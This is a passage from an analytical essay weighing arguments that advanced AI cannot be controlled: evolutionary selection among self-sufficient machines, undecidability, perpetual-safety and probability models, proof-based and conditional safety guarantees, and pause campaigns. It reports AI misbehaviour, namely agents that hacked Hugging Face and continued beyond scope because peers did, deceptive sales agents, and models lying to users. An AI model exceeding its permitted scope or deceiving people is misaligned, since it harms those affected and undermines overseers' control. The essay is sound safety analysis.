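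The comparison shows that control is incomplete, but it doesn't show that control is insufficient. As with the hashiness model, what matters is speed, in this case how fast the harmful variants spread compared with how fast the system removes them. Suppose that for every other part there are $r$ parts of a growth-oriented type, which makes a share $s$ more copies of itself in each generation, and that the control system finds and removes a share $c$ of them. Then in the next generation the ratio is:

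$$r' = (1+s)(1-c)\,r$$

If $s$ is 1% and nothing removes these parts, a type that starts at one in a million will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which is why defenders take tiny advantages seriously. But if the control system removes just 1% of these parts per generation and misses the other 99%, the ratio still falls, because $1.01 \times 0.99$ is slightly less than 1.

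Ellen answers that correction removes the variants it can detect and leaves those it can't, as a pesticide leaves the resistant insects. For an undetectable variant, $c$ is zero, so it spreads as if there were no control. This is the best argument for step 5, and it means that the average quality of error correction isn't a good guide to safety.

A variant can't easily spread without becoming noticeable, though. The reason it spreads may be hidden, but an auditor can count chips and find too many of them without knowing why. The more the variant spreads, the easier it is to find this way. A side effect that all the parts share, such as a chemical that slowly builds up in the soil, would be the dangerous case, because no particular part would stand out. But people can measure many such effects too. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and locally control temperature and pressure, but says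 that innumerable other conditions would escape them. To prove step 5, someone would have to show that at least one of these conditions must become lethal before anyone could detect and reverse it.

Ellen asks critics to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for a machine to model. That is reasonable to ask of someone who says self-sufficient machinery would be safe, but a critic who only doubts that it must be lethal doesn't have to show that it would be safe.

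### Copying, learning and redundancy

Selection needs variation, and engineers can copy information almost perfectly. Suppose a machine stores seven copies of its design and uses the majority version wherever they differ. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least four copies are wrong there is about $3.5 \times 10^{-23}$. A few more copies would make it even smaller. A population of machines that always built its parts from this design would have practically no inherited variation for selection to act on.

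Ellen agrees that this works for stored bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose code doesn't constantly change. But a machine that learns is supposed to change. Perfect copying protects old code against accidents, but it also preserves newly learned code, including code with harmful side effects.

The question then is whether a machine can learn without changing how it reproduces. In a simple case it can. A factory could build copies of itself from a fixed design while its computers learn to play chess. If nothing they learn can affect the building of factories, they can improve at chess forever without any selection for growth. So step 5 is false if it applies to "any system of any type", as worded. Defenders could reply that real machinery must apply what it learns to mining and manufacturing, where the effects of learning can't be separated as cleanly from reproduction. This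 is probably right, but it makes step 5 an empirical claim about how much learning affects reproduction.

Critics also point out that engineers already run very complicated systems with few failures, and that small errors don't have to add up. A defender answered with the example of Boeing. The company and its regulator had elaborate procedures and, after two 737 Max crashes, reason to tighten them, yet a door-sized panel still came off a plane in flight. The defender argued that control fails where nobody thought to check, and that adding more layers of control doesn't reveal what they all miss.

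The example is good evidence that control isn't perfect, but it does little to show that errors keep accumulating until everything fails, since the plane landed and inspectors then checked the other planes. But people make aircraft safer by learning from crashes, and they couldn't learn from a failure that killed everyone.

Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence could build 100 layers of defence, each of which would report any other that broke down. These layers would help a great deal if they failed independently, but all 100 would be no better than one against a harm that none of them tests for.

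Petillo's general answer is that a more intelligent AI is also more complex, and that the burden on its control system grows faster than the system's capacity. If this were proven, it would establish much of step 5. But Petillo says the claim depends on mathematics "beyond the scope of what I understand or can write about". There is also reason to doubt it as a general rule, because larger animals can evidently have better control over their cells. A blue whale has something like a thousand times as many cells as a human, but it doesn't get cancer anything like a thousand times as often.

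Petillo's own cancer analogy supports the defenders in one respect. Animals became good at suppressing cancer because those that were bad at it died before they had many young. If there were only one machine civilization, there would be no rivals to replace it when its controls failed. Even if there were many, selection among them would favour controls that protected machines, not humans.

### Self-restraint

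Human societies sometimes resist an incentive for a very long time. One of Ellen's critics gave the example of India, where most Hindus don't eat cows although they could. If a religion can protect cows for thousands of years, an AI civilization might have a culture that protects humans. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and humans need nearly the same environment, and that some people in India do slaughter cows. Almost all machines would have to show restraint, because a small group that kept expanding could kill everyone.

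The last point matters most. India still has plenty of cows even though some people eat them, but a small group of machines that doubled every year would soon be large if the other machines let it grow. Societies rely on police as well as everyone's self-restraint, and a large majority of machines could similarly stop a small minority. They would have to find it while it was still small, so the outcome again depends on detection.

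Falling birth rates are another counterexample. People in rich countries choose to have few children, which would be unlikely if evolution simply favoured whoever had the most offspring. This shows that intelligent beings can act against selection for several generations, but not that they can do so forever, because families with many children may pass on whatever leads them to have many.

Petillo sees a deeper difference between humans and machines. People damage the environment too, but they need it to survive, so they have a lasting reason to stop that self-sufficient machines wouldn't have. This point about incentives is sound, and it explains why examples from human history are only weak evidence here. But machines might have other reasons for restraint, as humans do when they protect pandas they don't need.

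Critics have also asked why the machines couldn't leave Earth, since the rest of the solar system has plenty of metal and sunlight. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. A population doesn't decide anything as a whole, and the members that stay behind avoid the journey and take over the space. This argument would be convincing if the machines were as uncoordinated as rabbits, but the cells of an animal are also a population, and they all go wherever the animal goes. Whether advanced machines would be more like rabbits or cells is an open question, and the theory's description of an AI as a population of parts mostly assumes the answer.

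### Different needs and the word "eventually"

Step 7 is easier to accept in part than as a whole. Machines and humans have different needs, but those needs become incompatible only if the machines change the environment everywhere. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and chip factories use chemicals that would kill anyone who breathed them, yet these factories operate near cities because the heat and chemicals stay inside.

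Something like this happened when early microbes began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life that existed. Many biologists believe that it wiped most of that life out. This shows that one kind of life can make the planet uninhabitable for another without intending to. But organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in the human gut. Defenders of the argument need a stronger result, because they claim that no refuge for humans would last.

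They also need some idea of how long it would take. According to Ellen, Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would destroy the biosphere in less than 500 years. The reasons given are that machines can copy code exactly and quickly, that factories can make new parts in days or months, and that the first such machines would start with functions humans had already developed. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but none yields a figure of 500 years.

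Ellen also makes the stronger claim that the chance of extinction must approach certainty over time. This would follow if the risk never fell below some fixed level. With a risk of 1% per century, for example, the chance of survival would approach zero. But suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and halves in each century after that, because the machines get better at correcting their errors. Then the total risk can never exceed 2%, even over infinite time. To support the stronger claim, someone would have to show that the probability of a fatal error can't keep shrinking like this, not just that such an error is always possible.

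### Is there a proof?

Ellen compares controlling self-sufficient machines to problems that engineers worked on until somebody showed they had no solution. One was designing a perfect distributed database, which keeps the same data on several computers. In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved the CAP theorem, which states that no such database can always be consistent and always respond if the connections between its computers may fail.

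To follow the proof, suppose two computers store a bank balance of $100, and the connection between them breaks. A customer withdraws $60 at the first computer and then checks the balance at the second. If the second computer reports $100, the database is inconsistent. If it waits for the connection to return, the customer gets no response. A more intelligent computer would face the same choice, because the record of the withdrawal wouldn't have reached it.

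The comparison is appealing because if "control", "self-sufficient machinery" and "staying safe" contradicted one another in the same way, the argument would apply to any AI, whatever its goals or intelligence. Ellen proposes to define the three terms precisely and then derive the contradiction. But the CAP proof describes one situation in which every possible response breaks a requirement, and nothing comparable exists for machines and humans. Engineers also still build distributed databases despite the theorem, by deciding which requirement to relax, and banks still use them.

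The defenders describe the argument's status in different ways. Petillo says that some people working on it consider it provably true. When a reader asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen asked whether the reader would recognise a whiteboard covered in symbols as a proof if somebody said it was one. He preferred to explain the argument in long conversations first, and to present the formal version once people understood the premises. In other discussions he has spoken of "formal reasoning" from premises to a conclusion, and complained that critics replace the premises with their own before rejecting the result.

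It is fair to ask critics to get the premises right, and new ideas can take time to understand. But a proof is valuable because strangers can check it without trusting or even meeting the person who wrote it. The Busy Beaver group's result, for instance, didn't depend on anyone's patience or goodwill. Landry's unusual way of writing is no evidence against his argument, but step 5, on which the conclusion depends, has no published proof that others can check. The hashiness project began as an attempt to supply part of one.

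One of Ellen's critics concluded that the argument shows at most practical difficulty, not logical impossibility. Ellen answered that practical difficulty would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That position is defensible, but it gives up the advantage of an impossibility proof, because a practical difficulty may vary between machines and may shrink as people learn more.

### Selection that people can influence

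In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection among AI systems could lead humanity to lose control of its future. This is a more modest claim than that control is impossible. He argues that selection will operate on AI systems because they vary, later systems inherit traits from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Competing companies and armed forces will tend to adopt the systems that bring them the most success, even if these deceive people or gather power. Over time, selfish systems would become more common.

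Selection among machines can begin while humans still decide which systems to use, even if no machines run their own mines. Suppose a company tests two sales agents and keeps the one that sells more, without noticing that it lies to customers. Competitors choose the same agent, and developers train the next generation of agents on its records. The market then favours dishonest agents even though nobody asked for them.

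Hendrycks also considers countermeasures, such as designing the motivations of AI systems carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. In the example, a regulator could fine companies whose agents lie, making honest agents more profitable. This is possible because people still do the selecting. Landry's argument is about a later stage, when machines no longer depend on people at all, and Landry adds step 5 to rule out any countermeasure. Without that step, the two arguments support a similar warning that an AI's good behaviour at the start does not guarantee that its successors will behave well, and that people would have much less influence over the outcome once the machines could maintain themselves.

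## If safety cannot be guaranteed, does it follow that advanced AI should not be built?

A valid proof that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system wouldn't by itself show that nobody should build one. The argument also needs the premise that people must not build a technology whose failure could be an irreversible catastrophe unless they can guarantee it won't fail. Yampolskiy relies on this premise when he writes that AI that is safer, but not 100% safe, doesn't offer "a sufficient level of safety" where humanity's survival is at stake.

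People often leave such premises unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. Of the 1,943 conclusions they examined, 76% depended on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated, and speakers left out value judgements more often than any other kind of premise.

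They also compared Yampolskiy's argument with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures at each stage. For example, he thinks personal AI assistants will block other systems' attempts to manipulate people, much as a filter blocks spam. If he is right, people could recover from the failures, and the missing premise wouldn't apply. The comparison covers only what the two men said on one podcast, but it suggests that whether a guarantee is needed is partly a factual question.

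### Aircraft, operating systems and presidents

If every technology needed a guarantee of safety, people couldn't use aircraft or most operating systems. The same standard would rule out presidents, since nobody can prove that a president with nuclear weapons will never order an unjustified attack. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation that a machine can, so if undecidability disqualifies an AI from a position of power, it disqualifies every human too.

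Defenders of the premise can reply that AI differs from these examples. A plane crash kills a few hundred people, and investigators learn from it. A president needs other people to carry out orders and eventually leaves office, whereas a faulty AI system could run as millions of copies that all make the same mistake. A hostile AI would also search for gaps in its safeguards, while turbulence does not target a plane's weak points. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Yampolskiy adds that the victim of a hacker can get a new password and credit card, but humanity gets only one chance to avoid extinction.

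These are good reasons to demand much more evidence of safety for a superintelligence than for an aircraft, but they don't show that the evidence must amount to a guarantee. Nuclear weapons could also cause an irreversible catastrophe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Most people would call this reckless, but they would ask for a better code and stricter procedures rather than proof that an unauthorized launch could never happen.

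Another problem with the premise is that not building advanced AI could also be an irreversible mistake. For example, a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped might kill everyone. This may be unlikely, but nobody can guarantee that it won't happen. A rule that demands a guarantee before any choice that might end in catastrophe would therefore forbid both building advanced AI and not building it. Defenders could limit the rule to disasters that people cause, excluding those they fail to prevent. Many moral philosophers accept such a distinction, but it is a further premise that no theorem about computation supports.

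### No certainty of harm either

Undecidability doesn't make it certain that an AI system will do harm. If no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe, then none can determine, for every program, whether it is harmful, because an answer to one question also answers the other.

Undecidability doesn't make harm likely. Suppose every program in some language begins with a six-digit number. If the number is 000000, the program runs HaltHarm, an example from Alfonseca and colleagues that harms people if and only if a given Turing machine halts. Otherwise, the program stops at once and does nothing. No algorithm can correctly decide whether each of these programs is harmful, yet at most one in a million programs of any given length is. If the programs that begin with other numbers instead did harm at once, the problem would be just as undecidable, but at least 999,999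 programs in a million would be harmful.

Safety is harder to establish than danger, because no amount of running a program can show that it will never do harm. This doesn't make danger more probable. On his podcast, Lex Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the probability that AGI will destroy human civilization at 99.99% or higher. Nobody can derive such a figure from the halting problem, so it needs other support.

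### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's main argument against building advanced AI is that it would have to stay safe indefinitely. He told Lex Fridman that controlling a superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers may do well with the next few models, he says, but the systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and keep encountering malicious people. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever on the first try, and it would have to run without bugs for a hundred years or more.

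The comparison between AI safety and perpetual motion is misleading. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would violate laws that apply to every machine, such as the conservation of energy, and nobody has found a law that makes AI safety eventually fail. A perpetual motion machine also has to run without outside energy, whereas people could keep working on an AI system's safety, just as a clock can run for centuries if people keep winding it.

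Software can be safe without being free of bugs, since most bugs don't kill anyone. Fridman similarly said that there is a big leap from unintended behaviour to the destruction of civilization. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with a system's capabilities, so a system that can affect all of humanity can also harm all of humanity. This is true of such a system's worst failure, but it doesn't follow that every failure would be as bad.

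A probabilistic version of the argument is better. Let $p_t$ be the risk of a fatal failure in year $t$, if there has been none before. The chance of surviving $n$ years is then:

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The result depends on how the risk changes over time:

| Yearly risk | Survival after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0 |
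| 1% in the first year, then half as much each year | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 97.1% | 94.9% | 92.8% | 0 |

Yampolskiy's conclusion follows if the risk stays constant. But if the risk shrinks fast enough, neither that conclusion nor Landry's claim that extinction must become certain holds. As long as no yearly risk is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number. A system can therefore carry some risk every year and still be unlikely ever to fail.

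In the last row of the table, the risk shrinks towards zero, but its running total still grows without limit. Eventual failure is then certain, but the chance of survival would take more than $10^{29}$ years to fall to one half. The universe is only about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old, so the certainty of eventual failure may matter very little for a decision today.

*Designing for perpetual control*, a post on LessWrong, starts from Yampolskiy's comparison and describes AI as a "perpetual learning machine", which keeps changing itself in response to the world. The post argues that if only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe, such a machine will eventually leave the safe states. This would follow if the machine changed at random, but the fraction matters much less if something checks each change and blocks the unsafe ones. One commenter objected that humanity also seems to be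 a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic applies to it. Human societies do keep inventing dangerous technologies, and their risk of destroying themselves may never fall to zero. Anyone who makes the argument from time therefore has to show that AI adds to the risk people would face anyway.

### Evidence that the risk is falling

Survival alone is weak evidence about whether the risk is constant or falling. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the yearly risk stays at 1%, and 98% if it starts at 1% and halves each year. Ten safe years would therefore barely favour the falling risk. Even a hundred safe years would be only 2.7 times as likely under the falling risk as under the constant one.

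Smaller failures with the same causes are much more informative. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% in the first year, we would expect about ten near misses that year. Over five years, we would expect about 50 if the risk stays constant and about 19 if it halves each year. Investigators could also find out whether faults return after developers fix them, and whether each new generation of systems fails in new ways.

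Großmann cites an incident that could count as a near miss. AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified this as misalignment. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Many careful investigations of this kind might reveal a trend, though a single incident can't.

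Falling numbers could also be misleading. Companies may stop reporting near misses, or AI systems may become better at hiding them. The risk per use can also fall without the total risk falling, because, as Großmann points out, even a very small failure rate leads to many failures when people use a system millions of times. If the risk per task halves each year, the total yearly risk stays the same if the number of tasks doubles each year, and rises by half each year if the number triples.

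Yampolskiy has a more serious objection to extrapolating from past failures. He accepts that people can keep up with AI for a while, but expects the gap in intelligence to eventually become too large. The risk could then fall for ten years and rise steeply in the eleventh, and the record of weaker systems, including their near misses, wouldn't show this in advance. People could reduce the danger by increasing capabilities in small steps and stopping where their methods of control begin to fail, but this works only if the failures appear before they become irreversible.

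### Who has to prove what?

Since nobody knows how the risk will develop, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown this for the control of AI. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against giving up too early, which says that anyone who declares safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, and a single working design would refute it.

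Yampolskiy's account of computer science is doubtful. The Busy Beaver group solved its five-state problem without knowing in advance that it was solvable. Yudkowsky is therefore right about research. But researchers who work on an unsolvable problem lose only time and money, whereas a company that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence could kill everyone. It makes sense to let researchers look for a method of control without first proving that one exists, but still require developers to have one before they build a superintelligence.

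Yudkowsky also distinguishes two meanings of "impossible": mathematically proven from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he wants to establish the first, but the second is enough to refuse permission to build. If an engineer can't explain how a bridge will stay up, a city can keep drivers off it without proving that no such bridge is possible.

The harder question is how much evidence a developer must provide. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal for AI to US Food and Drug Administration regulation, under which a company has to convince experts that a drug is safe before selling it. Drug companies do this with clinical trials, which give statistical evidence, not certainty. Requiring certainty from AI developers would amount to a permanent ban, while requiring them to show that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 would amount to a licensing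 rule. That rule would still be very strict, because ordinary testing can't establish such a figure for dangers that don't appear in the tests.

### A threshold instead of a guarantee

One way to set the standard is to compare expected gains and losses. Suppose that building an AI system brings a benefit $B$ if all goes well and a loss $L$ if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability $p$. The expected gain is positive if:

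$$(1-p)B - pL > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the loss from extinction is 99 times as large as the benefit of a safe system, the system is worth building only if the risk of extinction is below 1%. A larger loss lowers this threshold, but the threshold reaches zero only if the loss is infinite. Demanding a guarantee therefore means treating extinction as infinitely bad. But then any chance that not building the system leads to extinction is also infinitely bad, and the calculation no longer favours either choice.

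The formula compares building with not building, but people can also wait. Suppose that without advanced AI there is a 0.1% risk of extinction each year from other causes, and that advanced AI would halve this risk. Building it now carries a one-off extinction risk of 10%, but ten years of research would reduce that to 2%. The chances of surviving the next hundred years are then:

| Choice | Chance of survival |
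|---|---|
| Build now | 86% |
| Never build | 90% |
| Wait ten years, then build | 93% |

These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the order. If the one-off risk of building now were only 1%, building now would be best. If research couldn't reduce the risk at all, it would be best never to build. If an impossibility result showed that no amount of research would make superintelligence safe enough, there would be no point in waiting for more research, and the case for a temporary halt would become a case for a permanent one.

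The case for a temporary halt does not depend on an impossibility theorem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, argue from risk instead in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they call even that unacceptable. They argue that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They therefore propose that states prevent the creation of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades.

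Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. The ban they propose would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead. It would also impose costs on industry and could help authoritarian governments in some ways, but they consider the race towards superintelligence worse.

Critics can question the 10% figure because it comes from expert opinion, not observed failures. In one survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave less. But the argument doesn't require a risk as high as 10%, since even a 1% risk of extinction would be far too high by the nuclear industry's standards. A critic would have to argue that the risk is far below 1%, that a ban would be more dangerous, or that a ban wouldn't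 work. The halting problem is irrelevant to these questions of evidence and policy.

### Building only what carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro agree with Yampolskiy that people need a guarantee of safety, but unlike him, they think one is possible. They want developers to build powerful AI that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. They argue that even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem, and that cheap hardware can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. A fixed checker could approve an AI's successors in the same way, and Tegmark and Omohundro also want checkers built into the equipment around the AI.

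In one example, terrorists want to use AI to design and release a deadly virus. The design software would produce only molecules with a proof that they are safe for humans. Laboratory machines would need a proof of safety to make DNA, drones would need one to take off, and computer chips would run only certified programs. The terrorists would have to get past all of these barriers.

Some of the barriers are much easier to specify than others. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. It is much harder to state formally that a molecule is safe for humans, because this depends on biology that nobody fully understands. If the formal model of the human body is wrong, a molecule could be proved safe in the model and still be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that requirements such as "don't drive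 humanity extinct" are hard to formalize, and suggest starting with simpler problems such as computer security.

They also claim that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities. But a missing proof doesn't create a vulnerability. The program that does harm only if Goldbach's conjecture is false may be safe, although nobody can prove it. Their claim is more plausible for large, complicated software, where attackers have often found faults that the developers missed.

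The proposal would rule out much of today's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead help discover algorithms, which other tools would turn into code with a proof. In 2023 they thought this would soon be feasible, but they also called writing such code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. If powerful chips accepted only proven code, they couldn't run current language models until someone had solved both.

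Some critics doubt that formal verification can work for general AI at all. Haider's preprint *The Impossibility of AI Containment* quotes Klein's remark that nobody can verify the safety of a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways. This is correct only if the unexpected behaviour can be of any kind, and a filter like that of Melo and colleagues limits what the system can do.

### Guarantees with conditions

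*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a safety specification and a world model. The specification describes which outcomes count as safe, and the world model describes how the system's surroundings behave. The definition doesn't require certainty, because the guarantee may be either a proof or an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

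For example, a verifier might prove that a delivery drone has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a building on any flight, provided that the wind stays below a certain speed. If the wind is stronger, the guarantee doesn't apply. Let $\varepsilon$ be the limit that the verifier proves, and $\delta$ the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The true risk can then be as high as:

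$$\varepsilon + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1%, the total is about 1%. A better proof would hardly reduce it, so developers would have to improve the model instead.

Großmann makes the same objection in words. He considers an accurate world model a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. He gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how one protein binds to another. This looks harmless, but a new disease may later turn out to depend on a very similar process, and the same knowledge could then help someone make a weapon. The developers couldn't have included this disease in their model.

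Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that a world model needn't be complete and should exaggerate the system's possible effects where feasible. A model of the drone could allow for stronger winds than any ever measured. But a similarly cautious model for a biological research system might treat almost every discovery as a possible weapon, and the verifier would then approve very little. Conditional guarantees are therefore most promising for systems with a narrow task in well-understood surroundings.

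Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case for a research agent might include test results, a shutdown plan, and a proof that the agent can't bypass its network restrictions. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the argument is about one system in one setting. But a safety case is only as good as its weakest necessary assumption, and someone other than the developer should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

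### Living with imperfect control

Haider argues in a preprint that complete control of a superintelligence, which would include predicting all of its actions, is impossible, citing the halting problem, Löb's theorem and the order to disobey, among other things. Haider concludes that people should stop trying to achieve complete control and put their resources into monitoring, human oversight and early detection of dangerous behaviour, which would mean accepting a small error rate. This is a more modest conclusion than that nobody should build a superintelligence.

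This is reasonable advice for most technology, but Haider gives it for self-improving superintelligence, the case that worries Yampolskiy most. If a single error could be fatal, it matters whether the error rate is measured per action or per year. A system that makes one error in a billion actions will make three or four errors a year if it takes ten million actions a day. Haider and Yampolskiy start from much the same theorems but reach different conclusions because only Yampolskiy assumes that partial safety is worthless.

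*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) argues that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI. The paper, from a group around Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, proposes making use of misalignment by having AI agents with different goals compete, so that those closest to human interests would keep the others in check. The impossibility proof again relies on the halting problem, so it leaves open whether people could align a particular system.

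To support the proposal, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates between language models and analyzed 1,029 comments. A human expert argued against human-centred values in the debates between proprietary models, while two of the models had instructions to do so in the debates between open models. The open models changed their positions more often and expressed a wider range of views, and the researchers interpret this diversity as a source of resilience.

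The experiment measured opinions in a debate, not harmful actions, so it doesn't show that diversity makes AI safer. It also changed the type of model and the type of provocateur at once, so we can't tell which caused the difference. One could even draw the opposite conclusion, because if two subversive models can persuade most of the others to tolerate their arguments, a harmful agent might win allies in the same way.

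The group's 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, gives a mathematical reason for diversity among AI agents. It claims that if agents are independent and have unrelated goals, the probability that all of them become harmful at the same time falls exponentially as their number grows. With ten independent agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the probability that all of them do is one in ten billion, but the probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Diversity therefore helps if the good agents can stop a bad one, but makes things worse if one bad agent is enough to cause a catastrophe.

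Independence is also a doubtful assumption for systems that learn from similar data and communicate with one another. If there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes all the agents harmful, adding more agents cannot bring the risk below 1%. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues are less worried about this than Yampolskiy would be, because they think AI is unlikely to develop an intention to harm humanity on its own and see human misuse as the main danger.

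Großmann argues that alignment cannot be solved in general, and that it would not be sufficient anyway because systems that are harmless individually can cause harm together. For instance, AI agents could legally submit so many comments and applications that they overwhelm public offices used to dealing with people. He wants developers and institutions to monitor such effects, respond to them together, and make clear who is responsible for what an agent does.

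He therefore disagrees with MIRI, which he quotes as saying that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. He thinks a solution may never come and that people who wait for it may put off measures society already needs. This is a good reason to begin those measures now, but not an argument against a halt, since governments could restrict the most dangerous systems and strengthen their institutions at the same time. Resilience can also help a public office recover from a flood of applications by changing its procedures, but it does not address the extinction that Yampolskiy warns about, because nobody would be left to recover.

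## How have campaigns for a pause or a ban used these results?

MIRI, like most large campaigns, bases its call for a halt on the size of the risk. The claim that nobody can control advanced AI reached the public mainly through other sources, including a press release, an opinion article and a small protest group in California. The version that reached the public left out most of the conditions under which the theorems hold.

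### The press release

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can block every harmful run of every program while allowing all the harmless ones. *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's 2021 press release about their paper, turned this into a claim about control of any kind. According to the release, the researchers had shown that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI".

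Further down, the release gives a narrower version of the claim, that nobody can build an algorithm that ensures an AI never hurts anyone by simulating its behaviour and stopping it if it is harmful. This is closer to the paper, but it omits the requirement that the algorithm let harmless runs go ahead. Without that requirement, an algorithm could prevent all harm by blocking every run.

Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, adds in the release that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations. People would then not know whether it was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which he says would make the algorithm unusable. But engineers could give the algorithm an hour and block any run it hadn't cleared by then. This would remove the uncertainty, though it would also block some harmless runs.

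The release also leaves out the paper's caveats, including the admission that computability theory can't determine whether a superintelligence would be safe in practice. The exaggeration that dismayed CSER therefore began at an institution where some of the researchers worked. Still, the release contains no call for a ban or any other policy.

### Does safety research make things worse?

Tam Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls for a halt in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He writes that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem, and cites Yampolskiy's 2022 article as the reason.

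Hunt argues that any solution will be probabilistic, that AGI will probably turn into superintelligence almost overnight, and that a superintelligence will exploit even the smallest hole in its safeguards. He concludes that a partial solution is worthless, and also harmful, because executive orders, industry standards and safety research let developers carry on in the belief that somebody will have a real solution in time.

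Hunt credits Yampolskiy with finding that people can't understand or predict AI even when it is far short of superintelligence. This goes beyond what Yampolskiy wrote, because his proof of unpredictability applies only to a system more intelligent than any human. Yampolskiy also believes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

Yampolskiy told Hunt that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which could still be better than nothing. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

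Research doubles the chance of success in both estimates, but with eight billion people alive, an increase of one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, while an increase of one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life. No theorem supports either estimate. Both men accept that perfect safety is impossible but disagree about how much imperfect safety is worth.

Hunt's claim that safety research encourages dangerous development deserves more attention than his use of Yampolskiy's article, and it doesn't depend on an impossibility result. Suppose that without safety research there is a 40% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and a 99% chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. The total risk is then 39.6%. If research lowers the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe to 98%, but reassures governments so much that the chance of building one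 rises to 50%, the total risk rises to 49%. With numbers like Yampolskiy's, research does net harm if it raises the chance of building above about 40.4%.

If research could instead cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the chance of building would have to double before the research did net harm. So Hunt's argument is strongest if safety research achieves very little, and he needed Yampolskiy's article to show that. Research can also make people more cautious. Scher and colleagues, for example, support their case for a halt with documented misbehaviour by AI models, including lying to users and exploiting unintended solutions to tasks.

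Hunt also asked Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, whether such a large risk calls for an essentially perfect solution. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the standard depends on how the technology develops. Hunt wants a guarantee rather than a threshold like Leike's, yet he only asks for a global pause while people debate AI safety. If there is no solution, a debate won't produce one, and he should be asking for a permanent ban.

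### Stop AI's case for a permanent ban

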